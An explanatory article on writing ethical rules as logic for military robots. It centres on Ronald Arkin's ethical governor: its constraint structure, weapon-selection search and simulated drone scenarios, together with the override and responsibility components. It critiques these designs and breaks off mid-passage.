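# Building ethical rules into a robot's decision architecture as explicit logic: military robots and the ethical governor

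## What it means to write a robot's ethics as logic

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and philosophy that tries to build machines whose behaviour meets ethical standards. One approach takes rules that already bind people, rewrites them as formulas of logic, and puts the formulas into a robot's software, which tests each action against them before the robot acts. Other approaches train a system on examples of good conduct, or have it pick the action that scores best on some measure of good outcomes. The field is small. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched the literature and found 48 machines that someone had built or described closely enough to build. Much of the best-known work with logical rules concerns military robots, in particular autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action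 once activated.

### Safe by design, or equipped with rules

Most of the field uses vocabulary from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* calls a machine an implicit ethical agent when its designers have built safety or security into the way it works. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit device warns the pilot when the ground is near. Nothing inside the cash machine represents the idea that short-changing a customer is wrong. An explicit ethical agent holds ethical information, applies it to a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A drone with a mechanical lock that keeps its weapon from firing outside a test range is safe by design, while one whose software stores a ban on attacking hospitals and checks each target against it has an explicit rule.

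The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is less clear than the examples suggest. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) instead say that an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it, however its software works. They therefore classify a vehicle fitted with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed action against explicit rules, as an implicit agent. The same vehicle looks explicit by Moor's test, which Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise as whether normative premises appear directly in a machine's programming or reasoning.

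The distinction matters because the two kinds of agent call for different evidence. If a machine cannot break a rule, engineers can try to guarantee that certain behaviours never occur. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that for a machine that uses its own judgement, anyone can guarantee at most that certain considerations always enter the decision. Their example is a car that breaks a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, which a car unable to break the rule could not do. Logic-based military robots mostly aim to combine rules that a lawyer can read and amend with behaviour that an engineer can guarantee, but they give up the discretion that lets the car avoid the accident.

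### Where a rule can enter the robot

A robot's perception software turns sensor readings into statements about its surroundings, for instance that a truck is probably standing 400 metres ahead. Until the mid-1980s, most designers fed such statements to a planner and had the robot carry out the finished plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes two problems with this approach. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime, and a single unexpected result could leave the robot carrying out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances, sometimes while a researcher chased it to reach the emergency stop.

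Around 1990, several groups arrived at much the same remedy of separating the software by speed. A deliberative planner does the slow work of searching and predicting. A reactive controller connects the sensors to the actuators (the motors and, on an armed robot, the weapon release) in loops fast enough to keep the machine stable. A sequencer between them selects which behaviour the controller runs at a given moment. Engineers also use "controller" more broadly for whatever part of the software proposes actions, whether programmed by hand or trained on data.

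This layout offers three places for an ethical rule.

- **Inside the planner.** The planner discards any plan that breaks the rule and goes on searching, so the robot can end up with a lawful plan instead of a refusal. Any assurance then rests on the planner's predictions, and the fast controller may still react to events that no plan covered.
- **As a filter before the actuators.** The filter takes whatever action the controller proposes and passes, changes or blocks it. Nobody has to trust the controller, which makes the arrangement attractive for learned ones. But the filter must answer at the speed of the control loop, and a robot that has already flown into a bad position may have no good action left to pass.
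- **In a check before the mission.** People have time to think at this stage, and they can refuse the mission outright. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, built a prototype for it. Nobody knows yet, though, who will be standing next to the target when the robot arrives.

Arkin distinguished early on between using ethical rules to filter a robot's behaviour and using them to plan it. The abstract of his 2007 report, reprinted in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, makes separate recommendations for suppressing unethical behaviour after the fact and for designing behaviour around ethical constraints from the outset. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) find the same split in current software that combines learned and symbolic components. Some of these systems apply rules after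 the learned component has chosen a behaviour, and others apply them during the choice.

A real system can handle ethics in more than one of these places. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot to which Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield added a fourth layer above the usual three. Every few seconds, this layer simulated the outcome of the robot's next move. If the simulation predicted harm, the layer interrupted the controller, as a filter would, and set new goals, as a planner would.

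### One rule written three ways

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its three basic operators attach to a sentence p: Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that p is permissible, and Fp that p is forbidden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, any one of them is enough to define the others. With ¬ for "not":

Pp = ¬O¬p (p is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory)

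Fp = O¬p (p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

Op = ¬P¬p (p is obligatory if its opposite is not permissible)

Logicians usually interpret these formulas by considering all the acceptable alternatives to the present situation. Op is true if p holds in every one of them, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. This pattern copies the older logic of necessity and possibility, in which whatever is necessary is also true. But Op can be true while p is false, because people and machines violate obligations.

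Now take the rule "do not fire on a hospital". The simplest version is a propositional test, built from plain true-or-false statements. Let h stand for "the target is a hospital" and f for "the proposed action is to fire on the target". The software blocks the action whenever

h ∧ f

is true, where ∧ means "and". This turns the rule into something a computer can evaluate almost instantly, given an answer about the target. The formula itself, however, only describes a situation. The ban lies in the surrounding program, which treats "true" as the signal to block. Change one line of that program and the same formula triggers an attack.

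A deontic operator moves the ban into the formula. Let q stand for "a hospital comes under fire". The rule is then

Fq, or equivalently O¬q.

The rule and the fact are now separate, so Fq stays true even if q turns out to be true. The software can then record a violation and look up what must be done next. (Rules about what to do after a breach, called contrary-to-duty obligations, produce some of deontic logic's best-known paradoxes.) The software can also compare rules with each other. Suppose an order requires an attack on every building in a block that includes a hospital. The order implies Oq, while the ban implies O¬q. Standard deontic logic has an axiom, Oq → ¬O¬q, that rules out both being true, so a program checking the orders could flag the conflict before the robot leaves base.

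What Fq leaves out is any mention of who must do what. An action logic adds the agent. Write Eq for "the robot brings it about that q", and two different duties come apart:

O¬Eq: the robot must not itself bring a hospital under fire.

OE¬q: the robot must bring it about that no hospital comes under fire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a candle to distinguish a duty not to cause something (O¬Eq) from a duty to prevent it (OE¬q). If Jane Doe ought not to light the candle, she can comply by leaving it alone. If she ought to bring it about that the candle stays unlit, she also has to stop other people from lighting it, perhaps by locking it in a box. A filter can make a robot satisfy O¬Eq by withholding its own fire, but it cannot secure OE¬q, which might require a warning or an interception, and therefore a planner. The Fourth Geneva Convention says parties to a conflict must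 ensure that civilian hospitals are "respected and protected", and the two verbs correspond roughly to the two formulas.

The extra precision makes the rule harder to evaluate. The software needs a label for the target to evaluate h ∧ f, but evaluating Eq requires a model of what each action would change, including how far the blast from a strike on the truck next door would reach. Logicians also disagree about how to define "brings it about".

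Even the third version is simpler than the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross states in *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts* that a hospital keeps its special protection unless a party uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit an "act harmful to the enemy". The law does not define this phrase, and in case of doubt the presumption favours the hospital. An attacker must also give a warning first, according to Emergency Live's *Protecting Hospitals in Armed Conflict*. *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, a legal article from 2026, argues that a hospital's loss of special protection does not by itself make an attack lawful. An "unless" clause is easy to write in any of the notations above, but a programmer still has to find something a sensor can detect that corresponds to an "act harmful to the enemy".

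Rules do not cover every case. Sileno and Zurek treat a rule as a partial function that takes a situation and an action and either marks the pair forbidden, permitted or obligatory, or returns nothing. The designer must decide whether the robot may take an action that no rule addresses. Under a permissive default, every action that no rule forbids is acceptable, while under a restrictive default, only actions that some rule permits or requires are. If no rule covers an unfamiliar building, an armed robot may fire on it under the permissive default but must hold fire under the restrictive one. If the rules leave no acceptable action in some situation, they conflict, and someone has to resolve the conflict.

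### The law and the orders beneath it

The hospital rule is part of the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which govern conduct in armed conflict. Three principles of this law come up often in work on military robots.

According to the British Red Cross's *International humanitarian law*, military necessity allows a party to use only the force it needs to achieve the legitimate purpose of the conflict, and only if the law does not otherwise prohibit that kind of force. Distinction, which engineers often call discrimination, requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC's *These are the three basic principles of IHL* adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

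The principles apply in a certain order. According to Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, proportionality does not arise when the target is a civilian object, because deliberately attacking one is already unlawful. Engineers also sometimes paraphrase the principles loosely. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective needs. That is closer to necessity, and a robot built on this definition could satisfy its programmed rule while causing civilian harm that the treaty rule prohibits.

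Rules of engagement are orders for a particular mission that set out when force may or must be used. In the United States, commanders develop them with military lawyers. The rules must comply with the laws of war. In deontic terms, an order may make a legally permitted action forbidden or obligatory for the mission, but it may never permit an action the law forbids.

### Why armies attracted the work

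A household robot's designer would first have to decide whose ethics to write down. In the military, that work is partly done because treaties and orders already exist in writing, and a chain of command determines who may issue an order and who answers for it. Arkin told Robohub that the logic need not be deep, because the rules are so explicit in many cases. But in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he lists translating treaties and battlefield ethics into machine-usable form first among the "daunting problems remaining".

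That article also gives his moral case, which starts from how people behave in combat. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. A robot doesn't get angry, and it doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. Arkin concludes that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. The survey is decent evidence of human failings, but not of whether a machine can tell combatants from civilians, which Arkin also counts among the unsolved problems.

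The US military has funded research on robot ethics, though not always generously. The US Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years for a project he proposed in 2006. In *Ethical Robots*, an article in Communications of the ACM, he said this was far less than his earlier defence grants and might reflect the department's level of enthusiasm for the subject. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for university work on machine ethics in autonomous robots, according to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the more recent work by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues.

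### Verification and validation

A funder who wants to deploy such a robot needs evidence that its rules work. Engineers divide this evidence into verification, which shows that the system meets its written specification, and validation, which shows that the specification and the system built to it are right for the real task.

Suppose the specification forbids releasing a weapon within 500 metres of any hospital on the mission map. Engineers might verify the software by proving that it blocks the release whenever the map places a hospital inside that radius. Even if the proof is flawless, the robot could follow its specification and fire on a school that the map marks as empty, but where medics moved their patients last night. Validation would involve checking where the map comes from, how often it is updated, and whether 500 metres is enough for the weapon on board.

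Writing ethics as logic helps mainly with verification, because formulas are exact enough to prove things about. Validation has no comparable method. Nallur reports that researchers have not settled how to validate ethical machines objectively, and that many rely on moral dilemmas, counting an implementation as successful if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. If the designers chose both the dilemma and the right answer, this checks whether the program does what they intended, which is closer to verification.

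## Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a filter between a robot's controller and its weapons. Whenever the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor tests it against rules from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapon does not fire unless the action passes. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits without running it. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009) describes a prototype that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan built at the Georgia Institute of Technology and ran on a simulated drone. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit the Georgia Tech group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

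The prototype was one product of Arkin's three-year project for the US Army Research Office. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) called the goal an artificial "conscience" for a robot. The project also ran an online survey of military personnel, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. It found that 66% of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. Respondents were also more willing to apply a standard to robots the more concrete it was, and most willing to apply the laws of war. The typical respondent was a Western man in his 20s or 30s who already liked robots, so the survey is weak evidence of public opinion, but its results fit Arkin's decision to start from treaties and orders.

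### The path of a proposed shot

In the design, ρ is the response the controller produces. If ρ is lethal and breaks a rule, the governor must replace it with either the null response (no attack) or an acceptable alternative, such as the same attack from a different position. The prototype does this in six steps.

1. The evidence generator takes in the proposed action, the robot's sensor data, the geographical limits of the mission and any outside intelligence. From these it produces true-or-false assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" (an area where the mission orders allow attacks) or "target is near a medical facility".
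2. The evidence blackboard, a shared memory, holds the assertions. The governor recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action, so an assertion about where a truck stood a minute ago does not linger.
3. The constraint marshaller fetches every active constraint from two databases.
4. The constraint interpreter, a logic program based on the language Lisp, matches the assertions to the constraints' formulas and works out which formulas are true. It evaluates the prohibitions first and then the obligations.
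5. If the constraints allow an attack, the collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm within a limit.
6. The lethality permitter is the gate in front of the actuators. It either lets the attack through or, on a suppression message, converts it into non-lethal behaviour, which in the prototype means that the drone simply resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint blocked the attack, so that the planner or a human commander can try something else.

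Every step after the first depends on the assertions. In the design, the perception software therefore attaches a certainty λ to each label it gives an object, and people set a threshold τ for each kind of object before the mission. If the software labels a truck as an enemy vehicle with a certainty of 0.90 and the threshold is 0.95, the truck is not yet a legitimate target, but the robot may move to get a better look. Arkin's group assumed that sensors would one day supply such labels reliably.

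The governor can veto or change a shot, but it never proposes an action itself. Dennis and Fisher observe that most ethical reasoning software is reactive in this way. They contrast this with a later governor that Shim and Arkin built for health care. It monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face and hide the patient's feelings. When it detects a cue such as a raised voice, the robot steps in with words or a gesture. This version also gathers evidence and then applies rules, but its rules trigger interventions instead of blocking actions.

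### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a record with a formula for the machine and text for people. The prototype stores the rule on cultural property as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
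| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"TargetDiscriminated" means the perception software has identified the target with enough certainty. The interpreter uses the constraint's type, activity flag and logical form. The governor can use the origin and descriptions to explain a refusal to an operator. The general format has one more field, a classification such as necessity or proportionality, which affects only the order in which the interpreter processes the constraints.

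The two databases separate law from orders. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply on every mission, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Prohibitions may come from either source, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement, which matches the legal hierarchy between the two.

The logical form of the cultural rule is stricter than its full description. The description protects a building, but the formula protects an area around the building, along with any enemy soldiers standing in it. How much stricter the formula is depends on what distance counts as proximity. That number is in the evidence generator rather than the formula, so a lawyer who approved the constraint would not have seen it there.

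### When the governor permits an attack

Let D stand for "the target is sufficiently discriminated". Let B₁ to Bₘ be the formulas of the active prohibitions and R₁ to Rₙ the formulas of the active obligations. Let H be the expected harm of the attack and L the limit on harm for this target. The governor permits the attack only if

D ∧ (¬B₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Bₘ) ∧ (R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ) ∧ (H ≤ L)

where ∨ means "or". Every prohibition must be false, at least one obligation must be true, and the harm must stay within the limit. The procedure as a whole runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility.

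Any single prohibition can stop an attack, however many obligations call for it. If an order requires an attack that a law forbids, the governor blocks the attack because the interpreter evaluates prohibitions first. A program using deontic logic might flag the clash before the mission as a contradiction in the orders, but the governor detects it only when a target appears.

The robot holds fire by default. If both databases were empty, no prohibition would apply, but neither would any obligation, so the robot could not shoot. An incomplete set of orders therefore makes the robot shoot too little. A gap in long-term memory is more dangerous, because a missing law removes a veto while the obligations stay in place. That danger is a good reason for the two-key rule.

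A missing fact can also prevent a veto, because propositional logic has no value for "unknown". If nobody has marked a clinic on the map and the sensors miss it, the evidence generator has no basis for asserting that the target is near a medical facility. The hospital prohibition then comes out false, as it would if the clinic did not exist. The published algorithm sets a certainty threshold for identifying the target but none for identifying what surrounds it.

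The governor requires an obligation to attack, which is stricter than a restrictive default that would accept a permission. A soldier who is permitted to attack a convoy may also let it pass, but the governor has no constraint type for permissions. Its designers authorised the simulated drone to engage convoys on its mission, but the constraint that released the weapon read "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Anyone loading real rules of engagement into this system would have to rewrite each permission to attack as a duty to attack.

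The governor evaluates only what the controller proposes, so the obligation has no effect if the controller never proposes an attack. In practice, it works as permission to fire. Calling it an obligation is harmless inside the governor, but could mislead anyone who later copied the constraint into a planner, where an obligation would normally make the robot look for convoys.

### Deontic logic in the design, propositional logic in the prototype

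The design diagram labels the step that applies the constraints "Deontic Logic", but the prototype uses propositional logic. The ban is therefore in the constraint's type field rather than in its formula. If someone set the cultural constraint's type to obligation, the same formula would count in favour of firing.

Later descriptions mention a third logic, first-order predicate logic. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) write in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the governor needs only this logic, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement already state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They consider deontic logic more suitable for deeper reasoning, for example in health care. Arkin told Robohub that much of his group's work uses first-order logic. First-order logic can refer to individual objects and generalise over them, as in "for every hospital x, the impact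 point is more than 500 metres from x". But the cultural rule printed in the 2012 article is still two fixed assertions joined by AND, with no variables.

Propositional logic is a defensible choice for a filter that makes one yes-or-no decision at a time, although it cannot derive a new obligation from the breach of an old one. Arkin and colleagues note that a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace the Lisp interpreter without changes to the rest of the governor.

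Some of the governor's ethical rules are written into its program rather than its constraint databases. The check on certainty is one. Another applies when a prohibition blocks an attack because a known target has surrendered or is wounded. The program then has the robot notify friendly forces so that they can take a prisoner. A legal adviser who read only the constraint databases would miss both rules.

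### How the governor chooses a weapon

Once the constraints allow an attack, the governor must select how to carry it out. Arkin's group took its guiding idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer's 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are not disproportionate. Walzer thought this was too lenient on soldiers. His principle of double intention requires an attacker to intend both to hit the military target and to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians as far as possible, even at some risk or loss to himself.

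The prototype applies the principle by searching through weapons and firing positions. The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and goes through the positions from which that weapon could do so. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it calculates a value labeled "carnage", which covers structural damage and casualties among civilians, friendly forces and the enemy. It keeps the position with the lowest value. If that value is acceptable for the target's military necessity, the search ends. Otherwise, the estimator repeats the process with the next most effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, the governor suppresses the attack.

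The calculation requires figures for each weapon, all of which were hypothetical in the prototype. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles. The GBU-12 is a 500-pound guided bomb.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
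| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A second table lists how much collateral damage the governor may accept at each level of military necessity, which someone rates for each target from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These limits were hypothetical too.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor may accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
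| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The paper does not give the number of deaths at which low damage becomes medium or medium becomes high. Levels 3 and 4 have identical entries. At level 5 the table sets no limit, because "high" has no upper bound, so only the prohibitions can still block an attack. The legal rule of proportionality has no such exemption for important targets.

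The 2009 pseudocode also did not match the behaviour described in the accompanying text. Its main procedure goes straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target", with no branch for a search that fails, although the text makes clear that a failed search should suppress the attack. Arkin and colleagues added the missing branch in the version they printed in 2012. A reader can easily supply the missing step, but an engineer verifying a program against the 2009 pseudocode would be using a specification under which the robot fires after the search has failed.

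### Enemy soldiers in a cemetery

The prototype ran in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The simulated drone flew a fixed route over an area with two kill zones, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its orders authorised it to engage groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside the kill zones. The mission area held no high-priority targets, so the necessity level was 2. To test the governor, the designers had the controller propose an attack on every enemy target it identified. They expected a deployed robot's controller to have ethical constraints of its own.

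In the first scenario, the drone finds a muster (an assembled group) of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator asserts, among other things, that the target is discriminated, is a muster, is inside the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. This makes the cultural formula true, so the interpreter sends a suppression message. The governor reports to the planner which constraint blocked the attack, without weighing obligations or choosing a weapon.

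Arkin's group based this scenario loosely on a real event, almost certainly one in Afghanistan in July 2006. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the US military acknowledged that it had considered bombing more than 100 Taliban insurgents but decided against it after concluding that they were in a cemetery, probably at a funeral. NBC News, which published a drone photograph of the group, said that officers had wanted to attack but that the rules of engagement barred strikes on cemeteries. The military's statement gave no explicit reason for the decision.

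In NBC's account of the real case, the ban came from the rules of engagement, which a commander can change. In the prototype, it comes from the laws of war, which are stored in long-term memory. The stored rule lists historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charity, but not cemeteries. The simulated drone held fire because someone had classified this cemetery as a cultural landmark. That legal judgement is entered into the prototype as a fact about the map, before any logic runs.

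The governor also suppresses an attack only while the facts that forbid it remain true. It recomputes its assertions each time the controller proposes an attack. If the soldiers left the cemetery but stayed in the kill zone, the cultural formula would become false. The governor could then permit an attack, provided that an obligation covered musters. A human commander might well make the same decision. The officers in Afghanistan ruled out a strike on the group "at that specific location and time", in the words of the military's statement.

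### A convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi

In the second scenario, which later testing work reused, the drone identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. A regional hospital stands a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. At first no prohibition is true and the obligation to engage enemy convoys is, so the governor then searches for a weapon and a release position.

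The GBU-12 has the highest chance of success, so the estimator tries it first. One candidate position puts the hospital inside the circle of structural damage, which violates the hospital prohibition, so the estimator discards it. Other positions would damage the apartment building. No prohibition covers apartment buildings, but the harm would exceed the limit for this target. The estimator then finds a position from which the bomb destroys the convoy and damages neither building. The people in the taxi may die, but the table allows low collateral damage at necessity level 2, so the governor permits the attack.

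The hospital's protection is absolute, because no level of military necessity overrides a prohibition. The apartment building's protection depends on the level assigned to the convoy, and at level 5 the table would let the bomb hit the building. The taxi's occupants had the least protection and lost it because the necessity was set at level 2 rather than level 1. Arkin and colleagues call this necessity "relatively low" when they introduce the scenarios and "moderate" when they explain the strike, which suggests that words map only loosely onto the five-point scale.

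The cemetery and the hospital also have different rules. The cultural constraint blocks any attack on a target near a landmark, whatever the weapon. In the convoy scenario, the governor allows an attack on a target close to a hospital as long as the blast does not damage the building. If the programmers had swapped the two rules, the governor might have allowed a small weapon against the mourners and would have blocked the attack on the convoy. Nothing in the logic favours either choice, and both formulas would look reasonable.

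According to the weapon table, the bomb causes structural damage within 500 feet and can harm civilians within 2,000 feet. An apartment building 800 feet from the impact would count as undamaged, although it is well within the range at which civilians can be harmed. The paper counts only the taxi's occupants as potential victims and does not explain how the estimator treats people inside a building that the blast leaves standing.

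### Does the search minimise harm?

Arkin and colleagues explain the risk to the taxi by saying that no release position could completely eliminate civilian casualties. Under the published algorithm, this claim can only apply to the GBU-12 bomb, because the estimator stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. Once it had found a release position for the GBU-12 that met the limit, it did not evaluate the drone's four Hellfire missiles.

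In the weapon table, the missile harms civilians within 20 feet and the bomb harms them within 2,000 feet. A missile strike might therefore have spared everyone in the taxi, unless it was almost touching the convoy. Each missile has only a 20% chance of success, but if the shots were independent, four of them would have a 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% chance of at least one success. A commander could then weigh a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, with possible deaths in the taxi, against a 59% chance with probably none, but the algorithm makes that choice without calculating the alternative.

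The problem is easier to see with a less important target. At necessity level 1 the table forbids all collateral damage, so the bomb fails the test and the estimator moves down to the missile. The less important convoy is therefore attacked with the less destructive weapon, and the taxi may survive. At level 2 the governor accepts a risk to the taxi because the limit permits it, whether or not the mission requires that risk.

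In symbols, let w be a weapon, x a release position and H(w, x) the expected harm. The governor does the following:

1. Choose the most effective w for which some lawful x gives H(w, x) ≤ L.
2. For that w, choose the x with the smallest H(w, x).

The search minimises the harm from a given weapon but does not compare weapons to find the least harmful one. It puts effectiveness first and uses civilian safety only to choose among the options that remain. Walzer's principle is stricter, requiring the attacker to reduce harm as far as possible and to make sacrifices in doing so. A lower chance of success is one of the few sacrifices that a drone's operators could make, but the search has no step at which they would make it.

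The designers' ordering has some merit, because a weak weapon may miss or merely scatter the convoy, and a second attack would put people at risk again. Taken literally, a rule to minimise harm would also choose the chain gun almost every time, which harms very few people but rarely works. A better search would set a minimum chance of success, e, and then choose the pair with the smallest H(w, x) among all weapons that reach it. With e at 50%, the program would also have to consider salvos, because no single Hellfire qualifies. The extra computation would be small for a drone with two types of weapon. But someone would have to choose e, and so decide how much military success to give up to spare civilian lives. The 2009 algorithm also makes that trade-off, but through the order of a loop, where a commander is unlikely to notice it.

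### What two simulated missions can establish

Arkin said the scenarios were meant to evaluate whether the governor was feasible, and they support the claim that it was. The components worked together. A prohibition stopped an attack that the controller had proposed, and the search moved a bomb's release position away from a hospital. The prototype showed, for these rules and inputs, that a legal rule could be put into a form that a robot's software could apply to a target. Before 2009 it was fair to wonder whether anyone could do this.

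The scenarios are much weaker evidence about how the governor would behave in a war. As Dennis and Fisher note, the case studies supply the relevant information about the target in advance, so they test the governor's reasoning but not its perception. The designers also wrote the situations and the rules that resolve them. The paper reports no error rates or timings. The scenarios also don't bear on Arkin's larger hypothesis that robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers, since no soldiers faced the same decisions and the real officers in Afghanistan also held their fire.

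The constraint interpreter could have been tested much more thoroughly by running it on every combination of the true-or-false assertions in its formulas. If there are 20 assertions, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and an ordinary computer could check that the interpreter never permits an attack in any of them while a prohibition is true. That would verify the logic completely, but it would not show whether the assertions are accurate or the rules are right. The search for a release position is harder to test thoroughly because positions and distances vary continuously, and two scenarios sample very few of them. A systematic comparison of weapons would have exposed behaviour such as the choice of the bomb over the missile.

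The Army did not announce after the demonstration that it would use the governor. When Hyman, a journalist who interviewed Arkin for Communications of the ACM, asked whether the Defense Department planned to adopt the architecture, Arkin said he did not know. He said that researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in a finished project, though the department was still talking to him.

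## Overriding the governor and answering for the result

The ethical governor can block a shot, but its rules may be wrong, its sensors may miss something, and a commander may want the shot anyway. Arkin's group designed two more components for these situations. The responsibility advisor requires people to accept responsibility before a mission and handles attempts to override the governor. The ethical adaptor disables weapons on a robot that has caused more harm than it predicted.

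### Signing for the mission

Arkin and colleagues built part of the responsibility advisor into MissionLab, the software they also used to run the governor. Before the robot leaves, its operator goes through five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server standing in for the US military's information network checks these details.
2. The operator picks a mission from a library that a commander has already screened.
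3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time, and the operator ticks a box for each. News cases that raise similar ethical questions follow, along with the laws that apply to them.
4. The advisor does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

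The operator therefore reviews every obligation that could lead to a weapon's release, but only the newest prohibitions. This saves time because the laws of war rarely change, but it depends on operators remembering the prohibitions they have already learned.

In the design, the people who write the rules of engagement also take responsibility for them, and those who translate the rules into constraints take responsibility for the translation. Some decisions could still fall outside both responsibilities, such as what distance counts as "near" a cultural landmark, which is not part of any constraint.

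To test the advisor, an experimenter played a first-time user in two scenarios. In the cemetery case, the advisor displayed both the obligation to fire on the enemy and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other scenario came from video of an American helicopter crew who shot three insurgents planting a bomb. Two died, and the pilot was then told to kill the third, who was wounded. Here the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners. The test shows that the right text appears on the screen. It matters much more whether operators who read the text obey the law more often. Arkin's group had begun experiments on this, but the 2009 paper gave no results.

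### Overriding in two directions

During a mission, a person can overrule the governor to allow a shot or to stop one, but Arkin's group made it much harder to allow a shot.

| | Allowing a shot the governor has blocked | Stopping a shot the governor has allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, each with a separate coded authorisation | The operator alone |
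| What comes first | The operator reads an explanation of each violated prohibition and ticks it off | Nothing, because the stop takes effect at once |
| Who receives a report | Higher authorities, military lawyers and international authorities | The design names nobody |

Arkin described the stop to Hyman as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it".

The override that allows a shot rests on Walzer's view that a leader may break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. Arkin's group concluded that a robot should never make that choice itself. But the procedure only checks who is giving the order, and has no test for a catastrophe. The override could also be used for more ordinary reasons, such as to correct for a map that still shows a hospital demolished years ago. Arkin's group suggested that it might be wise to leave this override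 out, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

The logic they published for combining the two overrides has a flaw. Let G be true when the governor permits firing, and V be true when the operator overrides it. The weapon is enabled when W is true:

W = G ⊕ V

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so W is true when exactly one of G and V is true. An override thus reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the operator sees the robot about to fire on a bus and sends an override to stop it. At the same moment, the governor recomputes its evidence and withdraws permission too. Now G is false and V is true, so the weapon is enabled. The two-key check would catch this only if the software repeated it every time G changed. It would be safer to use separate signals, with A for a two-key authorisation and S for a stop:

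W = (G ∨ A) ∧ ¬S

A stop then always prevents firing, whatever the governor does.

### Guilt as a number

The ethical adaptor deals with harm that has already happened. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It then compares this with the damage the governor predicted. If d is the actual damage of one type, d̂ the predicted damage and t a tolerance, the adaptor registers guilt when

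d − d̂ > t.

Criticism from operators or friendly troops can also raise the guilt value. Arkin and colleagues stress that the word refers to a variable and that the robot feels nothing. They adapted their formula from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability that a person will feel guilty in a situation. The adaptor uses it to calculate an amount of guilt instead:

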